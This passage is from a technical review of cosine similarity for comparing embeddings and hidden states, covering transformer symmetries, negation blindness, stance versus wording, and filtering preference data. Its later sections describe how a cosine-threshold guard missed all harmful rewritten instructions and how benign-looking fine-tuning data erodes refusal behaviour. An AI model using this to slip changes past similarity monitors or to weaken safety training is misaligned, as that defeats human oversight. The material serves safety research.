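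Rotations are special because of normalisation. RMSNorm, the version in Llama and Qwen models, divides each hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotation doesn't change that quantity, but stretching some coordinates changes it by different amounts for different texts, and no fixed adjustment to the next matrix can undo that.

RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only rotations or reflections that can preserve the model's outputs are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Moving the gains into the next weight matrix allows every rotation again. LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*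 (2025) shows how to rewrite it as that subtraction followed by RMSNorm. The remaining freedom in the hidden states, according to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), is one rotation and one overall scale shared by all layers, neither of which changes cosine similarity.

So none of these rewritings can change the cosine between two hidden states in the main stream that runs from layer to layer. They also can't change the cosine between two differences of hidden states, because the differences rotate along with the states. The recommender is different in this respect, so Steck and colleagues' expectation that deep models will have similar problems, "if not larger ones", needs narrowing.

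Cosine similarity is less safe to use on vectors read after RMSNorm has applied its gains. Tripling one gain and dividing the matching column of the next matrix by 3 leaves the outputs unchanged, but it triples one coordinate of the vector in between, which can change its cosine similarity with other vectors. This applies to the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies, so each of its coordinates can be rescaled independently, exactly as under the first objective. It is safer to read the hidden state before the final normalisation.

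The queries and keys in attention heads can be changed even more freely, because only their dot products determine where a head attends. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that any invertible matrix can transform the keys without changing those dot products if its transposed inverse transforms the queries. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use to mark word order, limits this to separate rotations and rescalings of pairs of coordinates, but these can still alter cosines. One of their examples is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. It could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they propose instead measuring how much the attention scores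 would change, on average, if one key replaced another. This measure is the same for both sets of weights.

Although many sets of weights would produce the same outputs, training yields only one of them, and the cosines in that model are facts about it. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that anyone who wants to attribute the geometry to more than that one training run must show that it is stable across runs. This seems right, though a monitor with a threshold tuned on one checkpoint can rely on that checkpoint's geometry. The requirement matters more for general claims, such as the claim that language models represent two behaviours as separate things.

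### Two trained models can disagree

Two separately trained models need not be rewritings of each other, even if they produce the same outputs. Identifiability theory studies what they must still have in common. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) restates the theory's main result for models with a softmax output. If two models with vectors of the same size give identical probabilities for every input, and one model's vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final vectors into the other's. The spanning condition is easy to meet. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

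An invertible linear map preserves whether two vectors are parallel. If such a map relates two models' unembeddings, and the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" in one model, the steps are also parallel in the other. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a related "all-or-none" theorem: under certain conditions, such linear properties hold in all models with equal outputs or in none. Cosines of exactly 1 and −1 therefore stay the same, and so does the accuracy of a linear classifier. Any other cosine can change, because an invertible linear map can change the angle between two non-parallel vectors to any value strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

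When two models' outputs are only nearly equal, their representations may not even be linearly related. Nearness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues construct a pair of models in which each input's hidden state points towards the vector of its correct label. They form the second model by shuffling the first's label vectors among their positions and moving each hidden state with its label. Lengthening all the label vectors makes both models more certain of the same answers. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of vectors is a linear function of the other, never exceeded 0.001.

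Something similar happened in ordinary training when Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier several times with two-dimensional final vectors. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between them was 0.55. A nearest-neighbour search would have found different classes next to trucks, so the similarity rankings changed as well as the values. This is weaker evidence than the construction, because the two runs' outputs weren't close (the divergence was about 1.1) and two dimensions leave little room for ten classes. In a separate test on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so representations may vary less between runs in large models.

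*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) gives a better guarantee. If two models assign nearly the same logits (the scores before the softmax function) to all labels, their final vectors must be nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence between the models' outputs implies this only if it is small compared with the lowest probability that either model ever assigns, which is tiny in a language model. Intuitively, differences in the logits of very improbable tokens barely affect the divergence, but those logits also shape the geometry of the vectors.

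This matters in practice for distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, students that minimised the KL divergence reached 48.0% accuracy and a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with their teacher, while students that minimised the squared difference in scores reached 49.3% and 0.76. On a set of bird images, a student trained with KL divergence classified the birds well, but a linear classifier could recover attributes such as crest colour from its vectors at barely above chance (3%). A student trained to match the scores came within 17 percentage points of the teacher. Someone who distils a monitored model in the usual way should therefore not expect the teacher's stored directions to work in the student. These results all concern the final vectors, and identifiability in earlier layers is still an open problem.

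### Letting the model's own outputs fix the geometry

One response is to replace the ordinary dot product with an inner product that stays the same under any permitted change of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a causal inner product for this purpose. Two concepts are causally separable if either can vary without the other. For example, a word's gender and its language are causally separable because "king" can become "queen" or the French "roi". The causal inner product must make the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

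A formula follows from some strong assumptions. Suppose that d separable concepts, with directions g₁ to g_d, account for every token, so that each unembedding equals the average unembedding plus a sum c₁g₁ + … + c_d g_d. Suppose also that the amounts cᵢ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and choose the length of each gᵢ so that its amount has a variance of 1. If G is the matrix whose columns are the gᵢ, the covariance matrix of the unembeddings is C = GGᵀ. An inner product of the form uᵀMv makes all the directions perpendicular and gives them length 1 when

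GᵀMG = I, so M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹

Perpendicularity alone would allow other lengths, and so other choices of M. The inverse covariance gives every concept's typical variation the same length.

This is the formula for unembedding vectors. Hidden states transform the opposite way, so they need the opposite matrix, as Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, make explicit:

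- For two unembeddings, or better two differences of unembeddings, the inner product is uᵀC⁻¹v.
- For two last-layer hidden states, or two differences between them, it is h₁ᵀCh₂.

In each case, the cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, with the lengths computed from the same formula. A linear classifier's weights belong with the unembeddings because they also multiply a hidden state to produce a score.

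Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their covariance is the identity matrix, so the new cosine equals the ordinary one, which is 0 for the first two tokens. The rescaling by 3 and 1/3 moves those two tokens to (3, 1/3) and (3, −1/3), and their ordinary cosine rises to 0.98. The new cosine is still 0. The variances are now 9 and 1/9, so the inverse covariance weights the first coordinate by 1/9 and the second by 9, and the inner product is 1 − 1 = 0.

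The hidden states (1, 2) and (2, −1) are also initially perpendicular. Rescaling turns them into (1/3, 6) and (2/3, −3), whose ordinary cosine is −0.96. Weighting the coordinates by the covariance, 9 and 1/9, restores the inner product to 2 − 2 = 0. Mistakenly using the inverse covariance would move the cosine even further from 0, to almost exactly −1.

In the hidden-state formula, h₁ᵀCh₂ is, up to a constant factor, the dot product of two lists of token scores, one for each hidden state, after subtracting each list's average. Two hidden states are therefore similar if they favour the same tokens. For recommenders, Steck and colleagues similarly suggest comparing users by their predicted interest in every item instead of by their learned vectors. Hidden states will still look alike under this formula if they all share an offset that favours common words, so the offset needs separate treatment.

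The assumptions are easy to doubt because the covariance counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including rare fragments, and real concepts may well be correlated across a vocabulary. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular, so perpendicular directions wouldn't confirm the theory by themselves. They also stress that the theory covers only the last layer. Nguyen and Leng use the same covariance for hidden states from other layers, which may work, but the theory doesn't justify it.

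Ordinary cosine may also be less arbitrary than the algebra suggests. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that although the training loss doesn't single out the ordinary dot product, gradient descent tends towards solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular under that product. This would help explain why uncorrected cosines often give sensible results.

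The three authors of the causal inner product have since argued, with a fourth colleague, that no single matrix is enough. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, object that the earlier approach deals in differences between scores, and the same difference can have very different effects on probabilities. They measure distance by KL divergence instead. For a small change δ in the last hidden state h, the divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately

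½ δᵀ C(h) δ

where C(h) is the covariance of the unembeddings weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns at h. The geometry therefore differs from one context to the next. A step from "he" towards "she" matters a great deal where the model expects a pronoun, and hardly at all where it is certain of a comma.

Park and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which links images and text. Steps that followed the new geometry changed the target concept and disturbed unrelated outputs less than simply adding a vector did. The method works poorly when nearly all the probability falls on a few words. If only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, C(h) contains no direction from male to female, so the required step is undefined. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix fixes this, but it brings back some of the ordinary geometry that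 the method was meant to replace. They leave the intermediate layers, where people often apply steering vectors, to future work.

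## When does cosine similarity track meaning, and what does it miss?

Cosine similarity ranks pairs of texts by meaning about as well as any simple measure when the encoder spreads its variance over many directions, as most encoders trained to compare texts do. But the ranking mostly reflects topic and wording, so two texts that make opposite claims in nearly the same words often score higher than two that agree in different words.

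### Nineteen encoders and nineteen measures

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested cosine against 18 other measures for comparing two vectors, none of which needs fitting to data. They included Euclidean distance, Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates) and the rank correlation between the two vectors' coordinates. The study used 19 encoders. Ten had contrastive training, and the other nine were ordinary language models whose hidden states Parupudi pooled into one vector per text. The sentence pairs came from seven datasets and had human labels for similarity, paraphrase or whether one sentence follows from the other. Parupudi then computed how closely each measure's ranking of the pairs matched the labels.

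The results depended on how much of an encoder's variance was in its single largest coordinate. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if that share was above 1%, and well spread otherwise.

| | Ten well-spread encoders | Nine crowded encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine's rank correlation with the labels | 0.602 | 0.324 |
| Gain from the best alternative measure | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Cosine after removing the top ten directions | 0.588 | 0.417 |

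Choosing the best alternative separately for each encoder and dataset makes the alternatives look slightly better than they are, but a single alternative, comparing coordinates by rank, still gained 0.053 on the crowded encoders. Across the 19 encoders, the largest coordinate's share of the variance predicted the gain with a rank correlation of 0.86. Model size didn't explain which encoders gained more, since Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is about as large, gained 0.004. The gain remained when Parupudi scaled every vector to length 1, so it doesn't come from the length information that cosine discards.

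To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the ten principal directions with the most variance and repeated the scoring. On the crowded encoders, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's lead over it shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank the lead by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because those directions held useful information. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause part of the problem, although removing them also removes whatever else they contain. They don't cause all of it, since the crowded encoders still scored well below the well-spread ones after the removal.

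Two encoders were exceptions to the link between training and geometry. E5-Mistral was trained contrastively but still has 2.6% of its variance in one coordinate, and the alternative measures improved its results. Multilingual BERT is an ordinary language model, but its largest coordinate holds only 0.5% of the variance, and the alternatives didn't improve its results. Measuring an encoder's geometry is therefore safer than inferring it from the training method. But two exceptions are weak evidence, and a well-spread geometry means only that cosine does as well as the alternatives. Cosine and the alternatives may all do badly. The datasets also consist of short, mostly English texts, so the rule may not hold for long documents or for comparisons between languages.

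The average cosine between random pairs was a worse guide. E5-large has an average of 0.70, but its largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, and no alternative improved usefully on cosine. Mistral-7B has a lower average, 0.47, yet counts as crowded. E5-large's average is high because its vectors share a common offset, which affects thresholds more than rankings.

### Comparing ranks instead of values

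A small example shows why ranks help on crowded encoders. Let a = (20, 1, 2, 3), b = (10, 1, 2, 3) and c = (20, 3, 2, 1). b differs from a only in the large first coordinate, while c has the same first coordinate as a but reverses the order of the other three. Cosine similarity to a is still higher for c (0.990) than for b (0.985), because c matches a on the first coordinate. Replacing each coordinate with its rank turns both a and b into (4, 1, 2, 3) and c into (4, 3, 2, 1). The rank correlation is then 1 between a and b, and 0.2 between a and c. Increasing the first coordinate further would not change its rank, which is already the highest.

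Rank-based alternatives to cosine predate today's encoders. *A Rank-Based Similarity Metric for Word Embeddings* (Santus, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that a rank-based measure matched cosine at estimating word similarity and beat it at spotting the odd word out in a group. *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues, 2019) showed that for common word vectors, cosine is almost the same as Pearson correlation between coordinates. Pearson correlation worked poorly for some sets of word vectors, and rank correlation did much better on those.

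Good encoders leave little room to improve on cosine similarity. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes dividing the dot product by the largest value it could reach if one reordered the coordinates of both vectors. The resulting measure equals 1 whenever two vectors with a positive dot product put their coordinates in the same order, as a and b do. It beat cosine in 71 of 77 combinations of model and dataset, which is too consistent to be chance. But the average improvement was 0.29 points on a 100-point scale, which is too small to change many decisions.

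A drawback of ranks that matters more for hidden states is that they can change under rotations that leave a transformer's outputs and cosines unchanged. Just flipping the sign of the second coordinate of a and c in the example leaves their cosine at 0.990 but raises their rank correlation from 0.2 to 0.8. A rank-based measure may work well on one particular model, but its result depends on a choice of axes that the model's behaviour doesn't determine.

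### How contrastive training gives the angle a meaning

Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, use an earlier result to split the contrastive loss into two parts. As the number of non-matching texts grows, the loss approaches (up to a constant)

−(1/τ) × average of cos(x, y⁺) + average over x of log [ average over y of exp(cos(x, y)/τ) ]

Here y is a random text and, as in the original loss, y⁺ is the matching text and τ is a constant. The first part pulls matching texts together, and the second pushes random texts apart.

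The second part also acts against the common offset. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the second part is at least 1/τ times the average cosine over all pairs. A large offset raises that average, which keeps the second part large.

But training can leave an offset in the cosines if matching texts score far enough above their rivals, because adding the same amount to every cosine doesn't change the loss. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), which describes a family of encoders trained this way, sets τ to 0.02. At that setting, a matching text whose cosine is 0.1 higher than a rival's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the rival's probability. An encoder can therefore achieve a low loss with nearly all its scores between 0.7 and 1, which may be why some well-trained encoders have such high baselines.

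Gao and colleagues also trained the same BERT model on several kinds of training pairs and compared how well the resulting cosines agreed with human similarity ratings on STS-B, a standard collection of sentence pairs. In one set of training pairs, people had labelled whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it.

| Pairs treated as matching | Rank correlation with human ratings (× 100) |
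|---|---|
| Sentence and one that follows from it | 84.9 |
| The same, with contradictions as non-matching texts | 86.2 |
| The same sentence twice, with random noise in the network | 82.5 |
| Sentence and one that contradicts it | 77.6 |

Surprisingly, the encoder in the last row had learned to place sentences next to their contradictions, yet its similarity scores still agreed fairly well with people's judgments of which sentences are similar. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an encoder can distinguish a claim from its denial.

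The rating scale helps explain this. It runs from "different topics" through "same topic" and "shares some details" to "equivalent", with no separate place for negation, as Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. A contradiction usually shares its topic and most of its details with the original sentence, so raters can reasonably give it a middling score.

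### Negation changes very few words

Cao took sentence pairs from STS-B and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. The encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 99% of pairs that people had rated very dissimilar, which is defensible because the negation at least shares a topic. But the negation was also closer in 52% of pairs rated roughly equivalent and in 23% of pairs that were nearly identical in meaning.

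One of the nearly identical pairs was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People rated their similarity at 0.96 out of 1. The encoder BGE-base gave the pair a cosine of 0.88, but gave the first sentence and its negation a cosine of 0.96. Of the nine encoders Cao tried on this example, eight scored the negation as more similar to the first sentence than the paraphrase was, and one scored the two equally.

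A negation usually changes one or two words, while a paraphrase replaces many, so comparing the two mixes up meaning with wording and can't by itself show that encoders ignore the word "not". In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separates meaning from wording by writing four variants of each of 20 starting texts. The variants either keep or reverse the original decision, in either similar or different words. Frias measured shared wording by dividing the number of words two texts have in common by the number of distinct words across both. A typical reversal scored about 0.72 and a full rewording about 0.06.

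Frias then tested nine encoder setups on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations of setup and task, every similarly worded reversal had a higher cosine than every differently worded agreement. When Frias compared only variants with similar amounts of shared wording, the chance that an agreement outscored a reversal ranged from 44% to 82%, depending on the setup and task. For the two best encoders, it was between 79% and 90% when both variants stayed close to the original wording. With only ten pairs of each kind per task, the individual percentages are rough. But the overall pattern suggests that good encoders do register a reversal, and that a large change in wording moves the vector further than a reversal does.

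A calculation shows how a clear signal can have so little effect on the cosine. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studies a model that matches images with text. It subtracts the text embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts, and finds that the differences point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. Their average length is 31% of the length of an embedding. If "X" and "not X" both have embeddings of length 1, the cosine between them is

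1 − 0.31²/2 = 0.95

So the negation is easy to see in the difference between the two embeddings, but it takes only 0.05 off their cosine.

A deployed tool doesn't get pairs with matched wording. Frias audited a guard meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The guard raised an alarm if the cosine fell below 0.60, and it missed all 56 harmful changes in the test. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99 and the harmful ones between 0.83 and nearly 1. Even a threshold tuned on the test data got a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The guard also performed at chance with the encoder that did best in the matched test. It did worst on changes of quantity and on changes from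 "must" to "should", which are easier to overlook than a negation.

This problem extends beyond negation and affects raw hidden states as well as trained text embeddings. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a paraphrase and a similarly worded distractor with a different meaning. A model passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, shared wording caused failures at every depth. The middle layers often did worse than the layers before and after them, and the later layers did best.

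Two trained encoders, Qwen3-Embedding and KaLM, were nearly perfect when the distractor replaced one named entity with another, but did much worse when it changed only a colour or a size, or swapped who did what to whom. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that contrastive training leads encoders to rely on the easiest clue that separates the training pairs, which is often the main object or entity. If few training pairs differ only in who did what to whom, training does little to make the encoder represent that difference strongly. The same weakness shows up in Parupudi's results for PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Even on the well-spread encoders, cosine's rank correlation with the labels was only 0.236, and no alternative measure helped, because better geometry can't make up for a distinction that training didn't emphasise.

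Different training pairs can make an encoder more sensitive to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an encoder on synthetic examples of negation and hedging greatly improved its results on negation tests and left its results on general tests similar. Whether this helps depends on the use. Someone searching for evidence that a drug is safe probably also wants to find evidence that it isn't. Cao therefore leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the coordinates that best separate negations from paraphrases, but only for tasks where negation matters.

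### Do people agree with statements that resemble their own?

On online deliberation platforms, people write short statements about a political question and vote on others' statements. If cosine similarity could predict those votes, a platform could use it to group like-minded people or estimate their views on statements they haven't seen. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this on data from 1,462 participants across three sources. For the two platforms with agree-or-disagree votes, they sorted the statements each participant had voted on into fifths by cosine similarity to the participant's own text. With all four encoders, approval rose steadily from the least similar fifth to the most similar, by 15 to 20 percentage points overall.

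This could happen because the encoder represents people's views, or because people who share a view also tend to use the same words. To separate these explanations, Blair and colleagues write the embedding of a text as the sum of two perpendicular parts. One lies in the directions that carry a person's stance on the topic, and the other contains everything else, such as style and wording. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine is then a sum as well:

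cos(a, x) = (stance part of a · stance part of x) + (other part of a · other part of x)

Cosine gives the two terms equal weight, so whichever varies more between statements determines the ranking. In the votes, the same statements may score high on both terms, and we can't tell from approval rates alone which term is responsible.

Blair and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite 875 of the participants' texts so that stance and wording conflicted, once with the same stance in different words and once with the opposite stance in similar words. For example, one participant had written that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The encoder sentence-T5-XL gave this text a cosine of 0.87 with the reversed version and only 0.82 with the version that agreed. The table shows how often each encoder gave the higher cosine to the right text, both for real statements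 that a participant had rated differently and for the rewrites.

| Encoder | Real statements | Rewrites | Rewrites, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65% | 48% | 80% |
| E5-large | 60% | 27% | 79% |
| BGE-large | 59% | 6% | 33% |
| all-mpnet-base | 58% | 8% | 27% |

Blair and colleagues conclude that cosine's apparent success on real statements comes almost entirely from features that merely correlate with preferences. That goes further than their evidence, which shows that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict. Suppose stance always adds 0.02 to the preferred statement's score, while wording shifts the gap between the two scores by a random amount, unrelated to preference and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Cosine would then choose correctly 66% of the time, and its advantage over chance would come entirely from stance. Yet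 the same encoder would fail on every rewrite if wording gave the wrong text a 0.1 advantage. Frias's matched comparisons also suggest some sensitivity to stance, since a BGE encoder was one of the two best there. The rewrites also keep the topic fixed, so they don't show how much of the original 15 to 20 points came from people approving of statements about issues they had raised themselves.

The embeddings do contain information about stance. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes to learn a separate linear map for each topic from the model's embeddings to 20 dimensions. Distances in the smaller space ranked 78% of the real statements correctly. They also ranked 81% of the rewrites correctly, although the map's training data included no rewrites. About 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough for the map to match an encoder retrained on synthetic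 examples in which stance and wording conflict.

That retraining needed no votes from the topic, and 750 synthetic examples were enough for sentence-T5-XL. Its accuracy on real statements rose from 65% to 69%, a much smaller gain than on the rewrites. When Blair and colleagues instead trained it on examples in which stance and wording went together, it reached only 59% on the rewrites, so the conflict between stance and wording in the training pairs mattered. All of these tests concern how one person would rank several statements, so they don't establish a cosine above which two people can be assumed to agree.

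## Can cosine similarity select training data for alignment?

Selecting training data is the least demanding use of cosine similarity because it requires only a good ranking. Ranking training examples by the cosine between raw hidden states can be much better than chance at finding those that weaken a model's safety. But this method has failed on some datasets, and much of what it detects is the format of the text. The more dependable methods compare gradients instead of hidden states, or keep the vector lengths that cosine discards.

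### How a preferred answer can lose probability

Much alignment training uses preference data, in which each example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such examples by minimising

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln (π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)) − ln (π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before training. β is a constant, and σ is an increasing function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

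The loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the preferred answer falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while the rejected one falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio rises from 2 to 10 and the loss goes down, even though the preferred answer is now half as likely. The combined probability of all other answers rises from 0.4 to 0.78. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, but they may not be. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

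They trace the problem to similar hidden states. Because token scores are dot products with the hidden state, lowering a token's score at one hidden state also lowers it at similar ones. Two refusals, for example, share many tokens and probably many similar hidden states, so pushing one down tends to push the other down too. To make this precise, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden states as free parameters and follow the training on one pair in very small steps. Besides some terms for the unembeddings, the rate of change of ln π(y⁺|x) then contains

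Σ α⁺ (h⁺ · h⁺′) − Σ α⁻ (h⁺ · h⁻)

The first sum runs over all pairs of token positions within the preferred answer, and the second over all pairs with one position in each answer. Each coefficient α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. The coefficients can be negative, but most were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. Setting them all to 1 and reversing the sign gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

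CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of each answer. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

### Why CHES is not a cosine

Suppose the preferred answer's hidden states add up to S⁺ = (2, 0). If the rejected answer's add up to S⁻ = (4, 0), the cosine is 1 and CHES is 8 − 4 = 4. If S⁻ is (1, 0) instead, the cosine is still 1, but CHES is 2 − 4 = −2. CHES is positive only when the projection of S⁻ onto the direction of S⁺ is longer than S⁺, so it depends on the lengths of both vectors.

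Despite its name, CHES does not involve centring in the sense of subtracting the common offset. If an offset m dominates the hidden states, an answer with n tokens has a sum of about nm, and so

CHES ≈ n⁺ (n⁻ − n⁺) ‖m‖²

This is positive whenever the rejected answer has more tokens, regardless of what either answer means. Razin and colleagues found the same tendency in real data from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. Over 99% of the dot products between Llama-3-8B's hidden states for different answers were positive, and the rejected answer was often longer in the pairs with high scores.

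For filtering, they therefore replace the sums with the means μ⁺ and μ⁻:

length-normalised CHES = μ⁺ · μ⁻ − ‖μ⁺‖² = μ⁺ · (μ⁻ − μ⁺)

The offset cancels out in the bracketed difference. If the individual parts of the two means are perpendicular to the offset, have length 1 and have a cosine of c with each other, the score is c − 1. With the offset of length 3 from the earlier example, the cosine between the two means would be 0.9 + 0.1c. Both measures rise with c, so they would rank answer pairs identically here. Their rankings differ only when the individual parts differ in length. The cosine between mean hidden states might therefore be a serious alternative to the normalised score.

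### Does filtering by CHES work?

Razin and colleagues first tested the original, unnormalised CHES score. They sorted the pairs in a preference dataset by score, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model with DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the preferred answers fared worse with each step up in score for every model, and they gained probability in the lowest groups. Sorting the pairs by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other) or by the dot product between the answers' last hidden states did not predict displacement.

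Neither rival score was a cosine or measured the difference in token count, which is an obvious, simple control because CHES correlates with it. Length may also cause displacement itself, since a longer rejected answer adds more terms to the downward push. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit of CHES by counting tokens.

In the second test, Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had some safety training. They generated two answers from each model to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled the answers as refusals or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model chose between two answers of the same type. DPO on these pairs should have made the models refuse more often. Instead, on the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar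 falls on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES prevented the fall and raised the refusal rates. Adding an ordinary training term for the preferred answers also prevented the fall, but raised the rates less. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the problem returned when they kept more.

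This shows that the filter can work, but not that it needs hidden states. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each, and the judge had already labelled every answer, so someone could have used the labels to keep only the mixed pairs. The published comparison covers the original data, the extra training term, the filtered data and a set of reference answers from other models. It doesn't include this simpler rule or a random 5% of the pairs. Less training could explain why the refusal rates didn't fall, though it would hardly explain why they rose.

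Later work has mostly extended the theory. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds a similar problem in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, where the probability of correct answers sometimes falls or barely rises. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) builds on that analysis and also arrives at weighted dot products between hidden states, but keeps the weights that CHES sets to 1. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines two badly affected cases from a model trained to use a search tool. In one, the correct and incorrect attempts were nearly identical. In the other, the incorrect attempt was longer and less probable, which supports the suspicion that token count matters by itself.

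*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests a cause that CHES can't measure. In its experiment, one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of other answers with similar meanings. With many pairs, updates from one pair interfered with related answers in other pairs. Razin and colleagues' theory allows for interactions between prompts, but CHES is computed for each pair separately.

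Developers also have simpler ways to choose pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each prompt and having another model score them. For helpfulness data, the developers kept a prompt only if the best answer scored above 6 and led the worst by at least 2 points. They also discarded pairs in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. *DCRM* (2025) instead adjusts the reward gap between two answers for the distance between them, and reports that higher values are associated with better training results. Random choice is also a serious baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) makes this point about choosing pairs while a model trains on its own answers.

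### Finding harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary instructions and answers can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the data contain nothing harmful. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether similarity to known harmful examples could identify the training examples responsible. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly, two public instruction datasets, once using the cosine between raw hidden states at the last token of the answer and once using gradients.

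An example's gradient lists how quickly the loss on that example changes with each of the model's parameters, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A small step of size η on example z therefore changes the loss on another example z′ by about

−η g(z) · g(z′)

where g is the gradient. If the dot product is positive, training on z also makes the answer in z′ more likely. This gives gradient similarity a direct link to what training does, which the similarity between hidden states lacks.

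The formula calls for the dot product, but He and colleagues found that raw gradients favoured short texts, so they divided each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same bias in a score based on a gradient's squared length, where over 90% of the selected answers were very short. Discarding the gradient's length removes a misleading signal here, but it also removes some real information about how strongly an example affects the model.

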